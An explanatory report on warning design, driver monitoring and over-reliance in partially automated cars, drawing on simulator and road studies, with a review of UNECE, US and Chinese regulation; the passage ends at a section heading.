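Drivers took over 0.37 seconds sooner when the gap between warnings was five seconds rather than three, a difference of about 10 metres of travel. Nobody crashed, and the gap had no significant effect on how sharply drivers braked or steered, so the study shows faster takeovers but not better ones. It also had no group that received a single warning. The participants had driven only about 200 kilometres in the previous year, and "attention please" was always followed by a takeover. Drivers might respond differently if they usually didn't have to take over after the first warning.

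In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested an early warning that is not always followed by a takeover request. Forty-one people did a task on a tablet in a simulated Level 3 car. In one drive, the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before each zebra crossing, with a gong, the spoken words "Please monitor" and a yellow eye on the dashboard. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, with a sharp double beep, the words "Please take-over" and an orange symbol of hands on a wheel. If nobody was crossing, the gong sounded again after the car had passed, and the display returned to normal. In another drive, the car gave only the takeover request, five seconds before a potential collision.

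Drivers looked at the road after the monitoring request. They then responded faster to the takeover request and stayed further from a collision than they did without a monitoring request. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the car.

Drivers who received the monitoring request had 12 seconds' notice, and those who didn't had five. The benefit could come from the earlier notice rather than from splitting the warning in two. In practice, however, a car can rarely predict 12 seconds ahead that a pedestrian will step out, though it can locate the crossing from a map. A monitoring request lets the car use that partial information to alert the driver early, without demanding a takeover at every crossing.

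### When drivers wait for the last alarm

In the NHTSA experiment that imitated Level 3, 25 drivers were free to use a tablet and received a staged alert with four phases.

1. A tone sounded and a message told the driver to prepare for manual control, with a countdown.
2. A voice and an animated display asked the driver to turn off the automation.
3. An orange message and a repeated tone told the driver to turn it off now.
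4. The message turned red, the tone became more urgent and the car began to brake.

Drivers took over after 17 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds when the car went straight to the urgent phase. At the test speed of 72 km/h, they travelled about 340 metres in those 17 seconds. Everyone took over before the third phase.

Blanco and colleagues point out that these drivers may have been following instructions, since the car told them to prepare and showed how much time they had. Finishing an email before taking over is reasonable at Level 3 if the countdown is reliable, but at Level 2 it would be over-reliance, and a countdown would encourage it.

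Waiting for a takeover request is dangerous when the car may not issue one. Lu and colleagues tested this in a third drive, in which the car issued a monitoring request before a hazard but no takeover request. Drivers responded later than when they received both signals, and some failed to respond. This drive always came last, after participants had learned that a takeover request accompanied every real hazard. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would fail on the road, but the order reproduces how people could learn to wait when a car is reliable.

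Drivers may also wait for a change of colour. The University of Glasgow's *Attention-grabbing virtual agents could help improve safety of self-driving cars* (2026) describes two experiments with 48 volunteers. They wore augmented-reality glasses and played an eye-controlled game while dashcam videos ran. Just before each video cut out, either a coloured bar moved beneath a hazard or an animated robot's head turned towards it. The volunteers then had to say what the hazard was and what would happen next.

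In the first experiment, participants who played the game did significantly worse than those who only watched the videos. In the second, the bar or the sides of the robot's head also turned red, and players predicted the hazard about 80 per cent of the time, as often as those who only watched. The robot worked about as well as the bar. But some participants waited for the red signal instead of paying closer attention to the road. No participants drove, so the experiments show how well they understood a hazard but not whether they would have avoided it.

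Whether a driver can reasonably wait for a takeover request after a monitoring request depends on how many hazards the car detects. Suppose, using invented figures, that one monitoring request in ten precedes a real hazard, and the car then detects 90 per cent of those hazards and requests a takeover. If no takeover request follows, the chance that there is still a hazard is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1 per cent. If the car detects only 80 per cent, the chance is about 2.2 per cent. If a missed takeover is 50 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for intervening is about 2 per cent, so waiting is just acceptable in the first car but not in the second. A driver can't tell from the warnings which car they have, so looking at the road is a much better way to decide.

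Early stages can also annoy drivers. A car that issues a monitoring request at each of 20 crossings on a commute would issue 200 in a five-day week, counting both directions. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Tijerina and colleagues (2017) in which frequent notices of uncertainty produced a cry-wolf effect when drivers rarely needed to respond. An early stage is therefore most useful where the car often needs help. Elsewhere, it may be better for the car to slow down without alerting the driver while it gathers more evidence.

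### Choosing the senses

A visual warning works only if the driver is looking in the right direction. In the first NHTSA experiment, 25 people using a Level 2 car received 18 alerts each while they did tasks on a tablet. Every alert displayed the words "take steering" with a yellow or a flashing red light, and half of the alerts also vibrated the seat. Drivers took 4.8 seconds on average to respond to the visual alerts alone and 1.3 seconds when the seat vibrated too. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 97 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds.

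Drivers who received only a visual alert took 2.9 seconds to respond to the red light and 6.3 seconds to the yellow one, and some missed the yellow light. When the seat vibrated, they responded equally fast to both colours. Colour seems to have mattered mainly because a flashing red light is easier to notice from the corner of the eye, not because drivers understood that it was more urgent.

Once drivers have noticed a warning, adding signals to more senses brings smaller gains. Liang and colleagues include an experiment in which drivers on the phone took over after an average of 2.56 seconds with a visual request, 2.11 seconds with a visual request and sound, and 2.22 seconds with a visual request, sound and vibration. These results suggest that adding sound to a visual request helps, but give no reason to add vibration as well.

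Huang, Derakhshan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, seem to have found the reverse, but their comparison favoured the visual warning. They analysed the behaviour of 157 people who met 12 sudden hazards in virtual reality. Visual warnings made people respond faster, but a voice saying "warning" did not. The visual warning was a red triangle directly in front of the driver, with a red square around the hazard. It was hard to miss and showed people where to look, which the voice did not. A spoken warning such as "pedestrian on the left" would have been a fairer comparison.

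Drivers must also be able to tell an early warning from a request to take over. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) argues that a cue about road conditions should use only one sense, because takeover requests usually combine several and drivers would be less likely to confuse the two. A soft sound or a brief vibration would be safer than a purely visual cue, which drivers easily miss. The stages can also use the same senses but different signals. Lu and colleagues used sound, speech and a symbol for both stages, but gave each a different sound and symbol.

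### How much to explain

At 150 words a minute, the speaking rate in Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a ten-word explanation takes four seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in that time, or about 11 metres per word. The last warning should therefore contain only a word or two, and any longer explanation should come before it or after the event.

Many takeover requests used in experiments give no explanation. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the simulated car at Delft beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. Drivers had to work out what was wrong and whether to brake or steer. Telling drivers which action to take could save them some of that effort, if the car has chosen the right one.

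Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested whether this benefit remains after an interruption, such as a phone ringing just after the request. Forty-five people watched videos from a driver's viewpoint and pressed keys to respond. A cue indicated either that they would have to change lane or speed, or only that they would have to act. In half the trials, they then had to judge whether a string of letters was a real word before responding to the driving task.

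Participants responded in 585 milliseconds after an informative cue and 628 after a general one. The informative cue saved 50 milliseconds without the interruption and 37 with it. A car travels 36 centimetres in that 13-millisecond difference at 100 km/h. The interruption did not slow responses overall, and it did not reduce the cue's benefit in the first few trials, which are the most relevant to a driver who rarely has to take over. Berger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interruptions are harmful and that designers should avoid them where possible.

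The experiment gives designers no reason to withhold useful information because the phone might ring. Participants always had to deal with the interruption first and could not crash while doing so, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the main danger of a call, which is that the driver may answer it. A car could avoid this danger by holding back calls and messages until the takeover is complete.

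Extra detail unrelated to the road can distract drivers. When the Glasgow researchers made their robot sweat and tremble, participants tried to work out what emotion it was expressing and often failed to identify the hazard.

At Level 2, the most useful warning may explain the car's limits rather than the hazard. Nearly all the drivers on the Volvo track looked at the obstacle, but most of those who crashed expected the car to avoid it. A voice saying "the car may not brake" would have contradicted that belief, while "please monitor" would have asked them to do what they were already doing. Researchers could test whether the first message works better by randomly assigning drivers to hear one or the other before they meet the same obstacle.

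### Adapting the warning to the driver and the road

A warning with a fixed lead time comes too late for some drivers and needlessly early for others. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. Suppose it predicts 1.5 seconds for a driver watching the road with both hands on the wheel, and 4 seconds for one looking at a phone. With a 4-second buffer, it would warn the first driver 5.5 seconds ahead (153 metres at 100 km/h) and the second 8 seconds ahead (222 metres).

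The buffer also has to allow for errors in the prediction. If either driver takes 1.5 seconds longer than predicted, only 2.5 seconds remain, and the braking required rises from 3.5 to 5.6 metres per second squared. Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about how well a car can make such predictions from gaze. They call gaze a validated signal ready for use, but also list it among the signals for which evidence is still emerging. Predictions from gaze would also have been too short for the drivers on the Volvo track who watched the obstacle and waited, because those drivers looked attentive.

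Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, studied adapting takeover requests to the road as well as the driver. In one simulator study, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In another, 29 people saw the request in their line of sight on the windscreen or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. They drove in town and country while typing text or searching for an item on a screen, as Level 3 drivers might.

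Gomaa and colleagues propose a longer time budget and a message on the windscreen for takeovers without a hazard in complex surroundings, and a shorter budget and a message lower down for hazards in simple surroundings. The second proposal makes more sense as advice on presenting a warning that is unavoidably late, because a car should not delay a warning it could already give. At 100 km/h, a car that waits until 4 seconds before a hazard instead of 12 travels another 222 metres before warning the driver. A driver who then took 2.7 seconds to start braking would have to brake at 10.7 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is more than most cars can manage.

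In *Time to Focus on the Road*, Lim, Kim and Lee (2025) aim to adapt monitoring requests to the urgency and seriousness of the traffic situation, varying how much a request interrupts drivers and how well it helps them understand what is happening. A car that adapts its requests still has to use each signal consistently. If the same chime means "look up" on one road and "brake" on another, drivers will have to work out its meaning when they have the least time.

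### A warning sequence for an uncertain obstacle

Suppose a Level 2 car travelling at 100 km/h detects something 333 metres ahead, which it would reach in 12 seconds. It may be a stopped vehicle in the lane or an object beside the road, and the car estimates a 10 per cent chance that it is in the lane. The findings above suggest the following sequence.

| Situation | Signal | Spoken message |
|---|---|---|
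| Possible obstacle at 333 m | Soft chime, yellow mark on the windscreen where the object is | "Possible stopped vehicle. Car may not brake." |
| Obstacle confirmed, or still plausible, at 194 m | Sharp double beep, seat vibration, red symbol | "Brake now." |
| Vehicle moves out of the lane | Soft chime, normal display | "Vehicle has moved. Keep watching." |
| Detection disappears without explanation | Yellow symbol stays on until the car has passed the place | None |
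| Driver brakes but the object was beside the lane | Normal display after the car has passed | "Object was beside the lane." |

The first message lasts about 2.8 seconds, so it ends well before the second stage. Meanwhile, the car slows gently at 1 metre per second squared. It has slowed to 80 km/h when it is 194 metres from the object, which leaves the driver 8.75 seconds instead of 7. A driver who then takes 4.5 seconds to respond needs to brake at only about 2.6 metres per second squared. But slowing down could suggest that the car has the situation under control, so the first message warns that the car may not brake.

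At the second stage, the car has to decide whether the remaining doubt justifies a request. Under the same 2 per cent threshold, it will often have to ask the driver to brake for an obstacle that is probably not in the lane. The last message in the table gives the cause of the request because drivers tolerate false alarms better when they can understand them, as Lees and Lee found with collision warnings.

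If the estimate of 10 per cent is accurate, nine out of ten first warnings will end without an obstacle in the lane. Drivers will therefore hear the car withdraw a warning far more often than confirm one, so the wording of the withdrawal matters. "Road clear" would be too strong, because the sensors show only that one vehicle has moved. When a detection disappears without the sensors showing that anything moved, the object may still be there, so the car should stay at the lower speed and keep the yellow symbol on until it has passed the place.

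Most of the evidence behind this sequence comes from simulator studies of Level 3 driving, so a manufacturer would have to test it with Level 2 drivers before using it. The test should include false alarms, to show whether drivers still respond after the car has withdrawn several warnings. It should also include a drive in which the obstacle is real and the second-stage warning never sounds.

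## Limiting over-reliance in everyday use

Drivers who hear a warning once in a simulator may hear it hundreds of times in a month of commuting, enough to learn how late it comes, how little they need to do to stop it and how rarely anything bad follows. Measures against over-reliance therefore have to keep working after drivers get used to them, which short experiments with new users cannot test.

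Few studies of partially automated driving have followed drivers for long. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to review research on Level 2 systems. The March 2026 review was a rapid evidence assessment, which is quicker and less exhaustive than a systematic review. The researchers searched for English-language academic work based on data from 2017 onwards and found 6,210 papers. A language model excluded 1,003 of these, and a researcher checked some of its decisions. After screening the rest, the researchers had 102 suitable studies and kept 59, giving priority to real-world driving and better methods. Thirty of the 59 used real cars, but only five tracked drivers over extended periods, and only one took place in Britain.

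### What drivers admit and what cameras record

Surveys suggest that misuse is common. In a survey of 2,032 people in Germany by the insurer AXA, reported by the Swedish news site Dagens PS, 44 per cent said that relying on assistance systems makes drivers less attentive. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 24 said they had used driver assistance to do something else at the wheel, such as eating or scrolling on a phone. But that figure doesn't separate people who did this once from those who do it regularly, and "driver assistance" can include systems that automate much less than Level 2.

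Results from recordings of real driving are more mixed. The Department for Transport cites Dunn and colleagues (2021), who found that experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do a secondary task with Level 2 automation on as when driving manually. New users tended to do less. In Stapel and colleagues (2022), drivers used the automation for about an hour. They made phone calls as often as when driving manually and did slightly fewer tasks that required looking away, such as texting.

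Longer studies suggest that drivers pay less attention as they become familiar with the automation. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments, everyday driving and a survey. At first, drivers paid more attention to the road with Level 2 automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler of the highways tested, and the car issued warnings more often as drivers gained experience.

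Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe a similar change in an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo S90. Later in that trial, drivers using the car's Level 2 system were more likely than manual drivers to look at and handle something unrelated to driving. A one-hour experiment would not detect this change.

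### Steering-wheel sensing and escalating alerts

Many Level 2 cars infer attention from the driver's hands. A torque sensor detects a turning force on the wheel, while a capacitive sensor detects touch. If the car detects neither for some time, it issues an alert that becomes more insistent until the driver responds.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded how 14 people adapted to such alerts over a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before, and all received about an hour and a half of training. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot monitored only the steering wheel. Its alerts had four phases.

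| Phase | Display | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | Small red hands, faster flashing | One short tone | None |
| 3 | Small red hands, faster flashing | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red hands, notice that automated steering is unavailable | Continuous tone | Car slows, and Autopilot stays off for the rest of the drive |

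The silent first phase could last about 15 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres. A driver looking at a phone might not notice it. However, 3,786 of the 3,858 alerts ended in this phase.

The alerts also did not reliably indicate whether drivers were holding the wheel. In 52 per cent of the first-phase alerts for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel. A resting hand may apply too little force for a torque sensor to detect. Lockouts occurred when the alert reached the fourth phase, and in eight of the nine with usable video, a hand was on the wheel when the first alert appeared.

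Drivers usually stopped an alert by nudging the wheel. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body to do this, and in 554 they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Autopilot also accepted. None of these responses requires the driver to look at the road, and first-phase alerts drew drivers' eyes away from it. The share of time drivers looked at the road and mirrors fell from 77 per cent before the alert to 56 per cent during it, while the share for the central display rose from 12 to 32 per cent.

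### What drivers learned in a month

Over the four weeks, first-phase alerts became more frequent and escalated alerts became rarer.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

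Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and replaced long periods of disengagement with shorter, more frequent ones. In support of this, alerts that began with no hand on the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, calculated by multiplying the alert rates by the share of alerts that began this way. In week 4, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert than in week 1.

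The evidence that drivers responded faster is mixed. First-phase alerts were about 0.4 seconds shorter in week 4, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put a hand back. Multiplying the number of alerts by their average length suggests that alerts were active for about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the last. So although fewer alerts escalated, drivers do not appear to have spent less time failing to meet the monitoring system's requirements.

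The researchers analysed recordings of only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one. These show that drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving around alerts as the weeks passed, but not how attentive they were over a whole trip. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation that took part in the study, argues that this adaptation shows the need for stronger safeguards.

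Lockout is the strongest of Autopilot's safeguards because drivers who ignore the alerts lose access to the system. Lockouts fell from nine to one, which suggests that the safeguard works, but only four drivers had any, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The decline may largely reflect what that one person learned. There was also no comparison group whose alerts escalated without a lockout, so the sound or the slowing of the car might have been enough to change drivers' behavior.

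Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. They may have missed the message or not understood it. Losing the system matters little in the last five minutes of a commute, but at the start of a long drive it could leave a tired person steering without help for hours.

A driver who cancels every alert in its first phase will never be locked out, however many alerts there are. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how often they have occurred during the trip. But when half of the alerts begin with the driver's hand on the wheel, counting them would also lock out drivers who are trying to comply, so manufacturers need better sensing before they make the penalties stricter.

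### Monitoring the driver's eyes

A gaze monitor uses a camera to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. The car typically issues an alert if the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set time. Watching the road is closer to what a Level 2 driver has to do than pressing on a steering wheel. The Department for Transport lists eye, head and body tracking, alongside wheel sensors, among the measures that researchers recommend.

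Drivers can learn this timer too. Suppose it allows four seconds of looking away and resets whenever the driver looks up. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 3.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second will spend 87.5 per cent of the time looking away without triggering an alert. The monitor should therefore also add up the time spent looking away over the last half-minute or so.

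The camera also needs a clear view of the eyes. People reviewing the Tesla recordings could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of first-phase alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Infrared lighting helps at night, but the car still needs a rule for when the camera can't detect the eyes. If the rule is to treat the driver as attentive, drivers can evade the monitor by wearing sunglasses, but if it is to treat the driver as inattentive, the car will repeatedly warn attentive people who are wearing sunglasses against a low sun.

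Gaze monitoring is a good way to stop drivers reading messages at 100 km/h. However, even a perfect monitor would not detect expectation mismatch, in which drivers watch an obstacle and assume the car will avoid it, as happened on the Volvo test track.

### Restricting the roads and sharing the steering

A car can use its map position to prevent drivers from switching on the automation where it works badly. The Department for Transport describes drivers using Level 2 systems on residential streets and in rain or fog, conditions the systems were not designed for. In a 2021 study it cites, this kind of misuse, together with phone use and similar tasks, accounted for nearly 60 per cent of safety-critical events.

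We cannot tell from that figure how many events a map would have prevented, because a map does not show fog or phone use. To judge whether misuse added danger, we would also need to know how common it was when nothing went wrong. If drivers misused the system 60 per cent of the time, finding misuse in 60 per cent of safety-critical events would not suggest any added danger.

A map-based limit is harder to get round than an alert, which drivers can silence by resting a knee on the wheel. But the limit confines the automation to roads where driving is easy, and the drivers whom Strayer and colleagues followed for several weeks lost attention on that kind of road. The limit removes some situations that the car can't handle, but makes it harder to stay alert for those that remain, such as a vehicle stopped on a motorway.

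Shared steering, which stays on when the driver turns the wheel, gives the driver more to do. In many other Level 2 cars, turning the wheel switches off the automated steering, which discourages drivers from making small corrections. The Department for Transport cites research in which drivers switched the system off by turning the wheel slightly and did not notice.

According to the driver-safety company eDriving, IIHS research found that drivers whose systems allow some manual steering are more inclined to take an active role. This fits the idea that people stay more involved if the car does not penalise them for steering. However, drivers who like to steer may choose cars that let them, so comparing owners of different cars cannot establish the cause. Even with these systems, drivers who don't want to steer can still leave the steering to the car.

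### Product names and what owners know

Names such as Autopilot may lead people to expect a car that drives itself. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* reports that 53 per cent of users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist felt comfortable treating their systems as self-driving.

The word "Assist" in the system's name may partly explain its low figure, but names can't explain all the differences. "Autopilot" sounds more like self-driving than "Super Cruise" does, yet fewer of its users were comfortable treating it as self-driving. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may matter more than the name, and the three groups of owners also differed. Isolating the effect of a name would require giving the same system different names and assigning drivers to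 them at random. The answers also describe what drivers feel comfortable doing, which may differ from what they do on the road.

Some owners don't know which systems they have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners and lessees of cars that, according to a catalogue, had adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Seventeen per cent thought their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29 per cent thought it had no lane-keeping assistance.

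Every car in the survey was supposed to have both systems, so the only mistake drivers could make was to say their car lacked one. A driver who makes this mistake may be startled when the car steers, and resist a correct manoeuvre. Believing that the car has a system it lacks is the more obvious cause of over-reliance, but the survey could not detect that mistake.

Owners who were correct and confident often said they had used the system, received clear feedback from the car or heard an explanation from the dealer. Mohammad and colleagues suggest guided first use and clearer status displays, and call for tests of both. Their survey cannot show that these would work, since people who already know about a system are also more likely to use it.

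Habits formed in one car can cause trouble in another. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers whose cars had various assistance systems. One was so used to a parking alarm that driving cars without one could be a problem. Others said they had lost confidence in parking without a camera. These are drivers' own accounts, mostly of systems simpler than Level 2, but someone who relies on warnings in their own car could wait for them in a hired car that doesn't give them.

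### Knowing that a car can fail and recognising that it is failing

Many drivers do not know the limits of partially automated cars. In one survey cited by the Department for Transport, only 9 per cent of more than 700 people knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Owners of Level 2 cars generally knew no more about such systems than other people did. There is only weak evidence that teaching drivers about these systems changes their behaviour.

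In one simulator experiment, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation each received one of three roughly five-minute briefings. The first gave only basic instructions. The second explained how the system worked and how its cameras detected other vehicles. The third emphasised the system's limits, including the effects of rain and fog. After 15 minutes of automated driving in stable conditions, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could, and the car requested a takeover.

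Drivers who had learned about the system's limits took over after a median of 2.8 seconds, about the same as those given basic instructions (2.7 seconds). Drivers who had learned how the system worked took 2.1 seconds, significantly faster than the group taught about limits but not significantly faster than the group given basic instructions. Trust rose in all three groups during the session, and the type of briefing made no significant difference to it.

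Each group had only 15 to 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from teaching drivers the system's limits. A takeover request also alerted every driver to the need to act, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether either briefing would help someone recognise a failure unaided. Drivers who learned how the system worked had looked at the car's displays for longer during an earlier event. That habit might help them notice a request, but it would not help if the car failed silently.

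A driver can know that a car sometimes fails and still expect it to work this time. If it fails to brake for one stationary vehicle in 100, the driver needs evidence that this occasion is different before expecting the car to fail.

The absence of braking could provide that evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car that is going to stop has begun to brake by a certain point 95 per cent of the time, and a car that is going to fail never has. If the car reaches that point without braking, the odds of failure rise twentyfold, from 1:99 to 20:99. This is a probability of about 17 per cent, well above a 2 per cent threshold for intervening. But a driver who doesn't know when the car normally starts braking can't draw this conclusion.

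A system's average reliability can also mislead drivers. Dagens PS describes tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research in which an MG ZS read speed limits correctly 91.3 per cent of the time on average over a long distance, but only 74.3 per cent of the time at the points where the limit changed. A driver who knew only the average would trust the display too much at those points.

Drivers also have to know whether the automation is on, because a list of situations in which it fails will not help a driver who thinks it is steering when it has switched off. The Department for Transport describes a simulator study with Renault employees in which 38 per cent of those using a hands-on system did not know that it could deactivate itself, and missed or misread the signals that it had.

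Training might therefore work better if it taught drivers what to watch for and when to act. In a simulator or on a track, they could see where the car normally begins to brake, then practise braking themselves when the car passes that point without slowing. The Munich drivers who had encountered system limits reacted faster, which suggests that practice may help. Confirming this would require a randomised test in which researchers assign people to practice, a briefing or neither, then surprise them weeks later with a different obstacle.

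### Hands-off driving with gaze monitoring

One argument for letting drivers take their hands off the wheel is that hand sensing is unreliable. A torque sensor can alert a driver who is already holding the wheel, while a driver looking at a phone can prevent the alert by nudging the wheel. The alerts also draw the driver's eyes to the display. A gaze monitor checks whether drivers are watching the road, which every Level 2 driver must do. On the Volvo track, requiring hands on the wheel did not detectably help drivers steer round an obstacle sooner.

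The case against hands-free driving is that it may change how drivers see their role. The Renault employees felt responsible for the car when their hands were on the wheel, and more like passengers when their hands were off it. Hands-free driving may also explain why a high proportion of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, although their answers cannot show that it was the reason.

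Hands-off driving also leaves less time to correct a steering error. The Tesla drivers took 2.6 seconds on average to put a hand on the wheel after an alert began. A car drifting sideways at half a metre per second would move 1.3 metres in that time, more than the space beside a typical car in a motorway lane. Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency than to a silent symbol, but not as fast as with a hand already on the wheel.

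These arguments support gaze monitoring more strongly than they support hands-off driving. A car can monitor the driver's eyes and still require a hand on the wheel, preferably checked by a sensor that detects touch rather than force. Hands-off driving is easiest to defend on roads where the automation rarely steers wrongly and the main danger is an obstacle that it fails to detect. To find out whether hands-off driving makes drivers more passive over time, researchers could randomly assign people to hands-on or hands-off use of the same car and gaze monitor for several months, then test on a track how they respond when the automation fails once without warning.

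### Cars that start manoeuvres themselves

Some newer systems can begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without asking the driver to confirm it, though the driver remains responsible throughout. The Department for Transport warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on existing Level 2 research when considering such systems, and calls for studies of how these systems affect attention and the interaction between driver and car.

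One reason for caution is that these systems change what happens when the driver does nothing. If a car needs confirmation before it changes lane, an inattentive driver will usually stay in the same lane. If the car doesn't need confirmation, it will change lane unless the driver notices a problem and intervenes. A driver who has not checked the mirror could let the car move into the path of a motorcycle that its sensors have missed.

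Requiring confirmation is only a partial safeguard, because drivers may learn to press the button without looking. Researchers could test both designs after several weeks of use by staging one lane change in which the mirror shows a vehicle the car has not detected. They should record whether drivers look in the mirror before the car moves, as well as whether they stop the lane change, because a driver who doesn't look until the car has begun to cross the line may be too late.

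## Judging whether a system is safe enough to use

A car that changes lanes without the driver's confirmation could be safe because it rarely makes mistakes or because drivers catch nearly all its mistakes. Whoever approves the car therefore has to judge the automation and the driver together.

### Multiplying errors by misses

Call an error critical if it would cause a crash unless the driver intervened. Let λ be the number of critical errors per kilometre and m the share that drivers miss or correct too late. Then

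unhandled errors per kilometre = λ × m

The table compares two invented systems.

| | Critical errors | Missed by drivers | Unhandled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 per 10,000 km | 1% | 1 per million km |
| System B | 1 per 100,000 km | 10% | 1 per million km |

A and B are equally dangerous but would feel very different to drive. Someone who covers 15,000 km a year would have to correct an error by A about three times every two years, and one by B about once in seven years. B will seem almost perfect, which is one reason its drivers might miss a larger share of its errors. A manufacturer that makes its automation ten times as reliable therefore can't assume that the car has become ten times as safe, because the car is no safer if m also rises tenfold.

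An average value of m can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a car makes 100 critical errors per million km. In 99 of them it drifts out of its lane, and drivers miss 0.5 per cent of these errors. In the other it fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, an error drivers miss 28 per cent of the time, the crash rate on the Volvo track. The average miss rate is below 1 per cent, yet failures to brake account for over a third of the errors drivers miss. An assessor should calculate λ × m separately for each kind of error and weight the results by how much harm each would do.

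To estimate λ, a manufacturer has to count the errors that drivers corrected as well as those that ended in crashes. It can log every intervention, but must then reconstruct what the car would have done if the driver had waited. To estimate m, it has to surprise ordinary drivers with a silent failure once they are used to the car.

Public data rarely show how often a system makes errors or what share of those errors drivers fail to catch. Crash reports give at most the product of the two, so they can't distinguish a system that mainly needs better automation from one that needs drivers to catch more of its errors. Disengagement counts include both drivers correcting the system and drivers simply changing their minds.

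Measuring the terms separately can also be quicker than waiting for crashes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that B has no more than one unhandled error per million km, a manufacturer would need to drive about 3 million km without one. If it instead drove 300,000 km without a critical error, and 29 drivers all handled a surprise error in a test, the results would support each of the two figures for B separately at the same confidence level. This works only if the drivers in the test behave as owners do on the road.

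### What regulators require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, governs the approval of cars with Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The car must monitor the driver and issue a request when the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the requests must become more insistent, and the car must eventually stop.

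The regulation also restricts manoeuvres that the car starts itself. The exemptions a manufacturer needs show where the limits lie. In Tesla's *Article 39*, its published evidence for European approval, the company asks for five departures from the regulation's 01 series of amendments:

- On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres itself and omit requests to hold the wheel, provided that it can monitor the driver visually.
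- On other roads, it may do the same.
- It may start a manoeuvre regardless of the driver's detected state, even while warning the driver about inattention.
- It may exceed the limit on sideways acceleration.
- In certain cases, it may exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with surrounding traffic.

The third request would create a new kind of conflict, because the car would be prompting the driver to pay attention while starting a lane change that only an attentive driver could check.

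The rules are moving towards what Tesla wants. A UN working party agreed in January to let cars start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation. Drivers could have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but not on other roads. A further proposal from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. These rules would still not allow hands-off driving in towns.

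UN Regulation No 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping. After the car requests a takeover, it must give the driver at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency manoeuvre to stop safely, unless there is a severe failure. Level 2 drivers are not guaranteed these 10 seconds. Ten seconds is slightly longer than the average of 8.65 seconds recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues collected.

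Neither regulation sets a maximum for λ × m, so a Level 2 car could meet every time limit for warnings even if its drivers miss too many errors.

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars and don't need government approval before selling them. The road-safety agency NHTSA can investigate the cars afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, found gaps in this arrangement in 2026. In its letter of recommendations, the NTSB says there are no federal requirements for recording data and no federal guidelines for Level 2 systems. It adds that manufacturers do not always know about crashes they are supposed to report to NHTSA. Official crash counts may therefore be too low, and nobody can calculate by how much.

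China has moved towards testing before sale. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. The draft combines tests of the automation with requirements to monitor the driver's hands and gaze.

### How consumer ratings treat the driver

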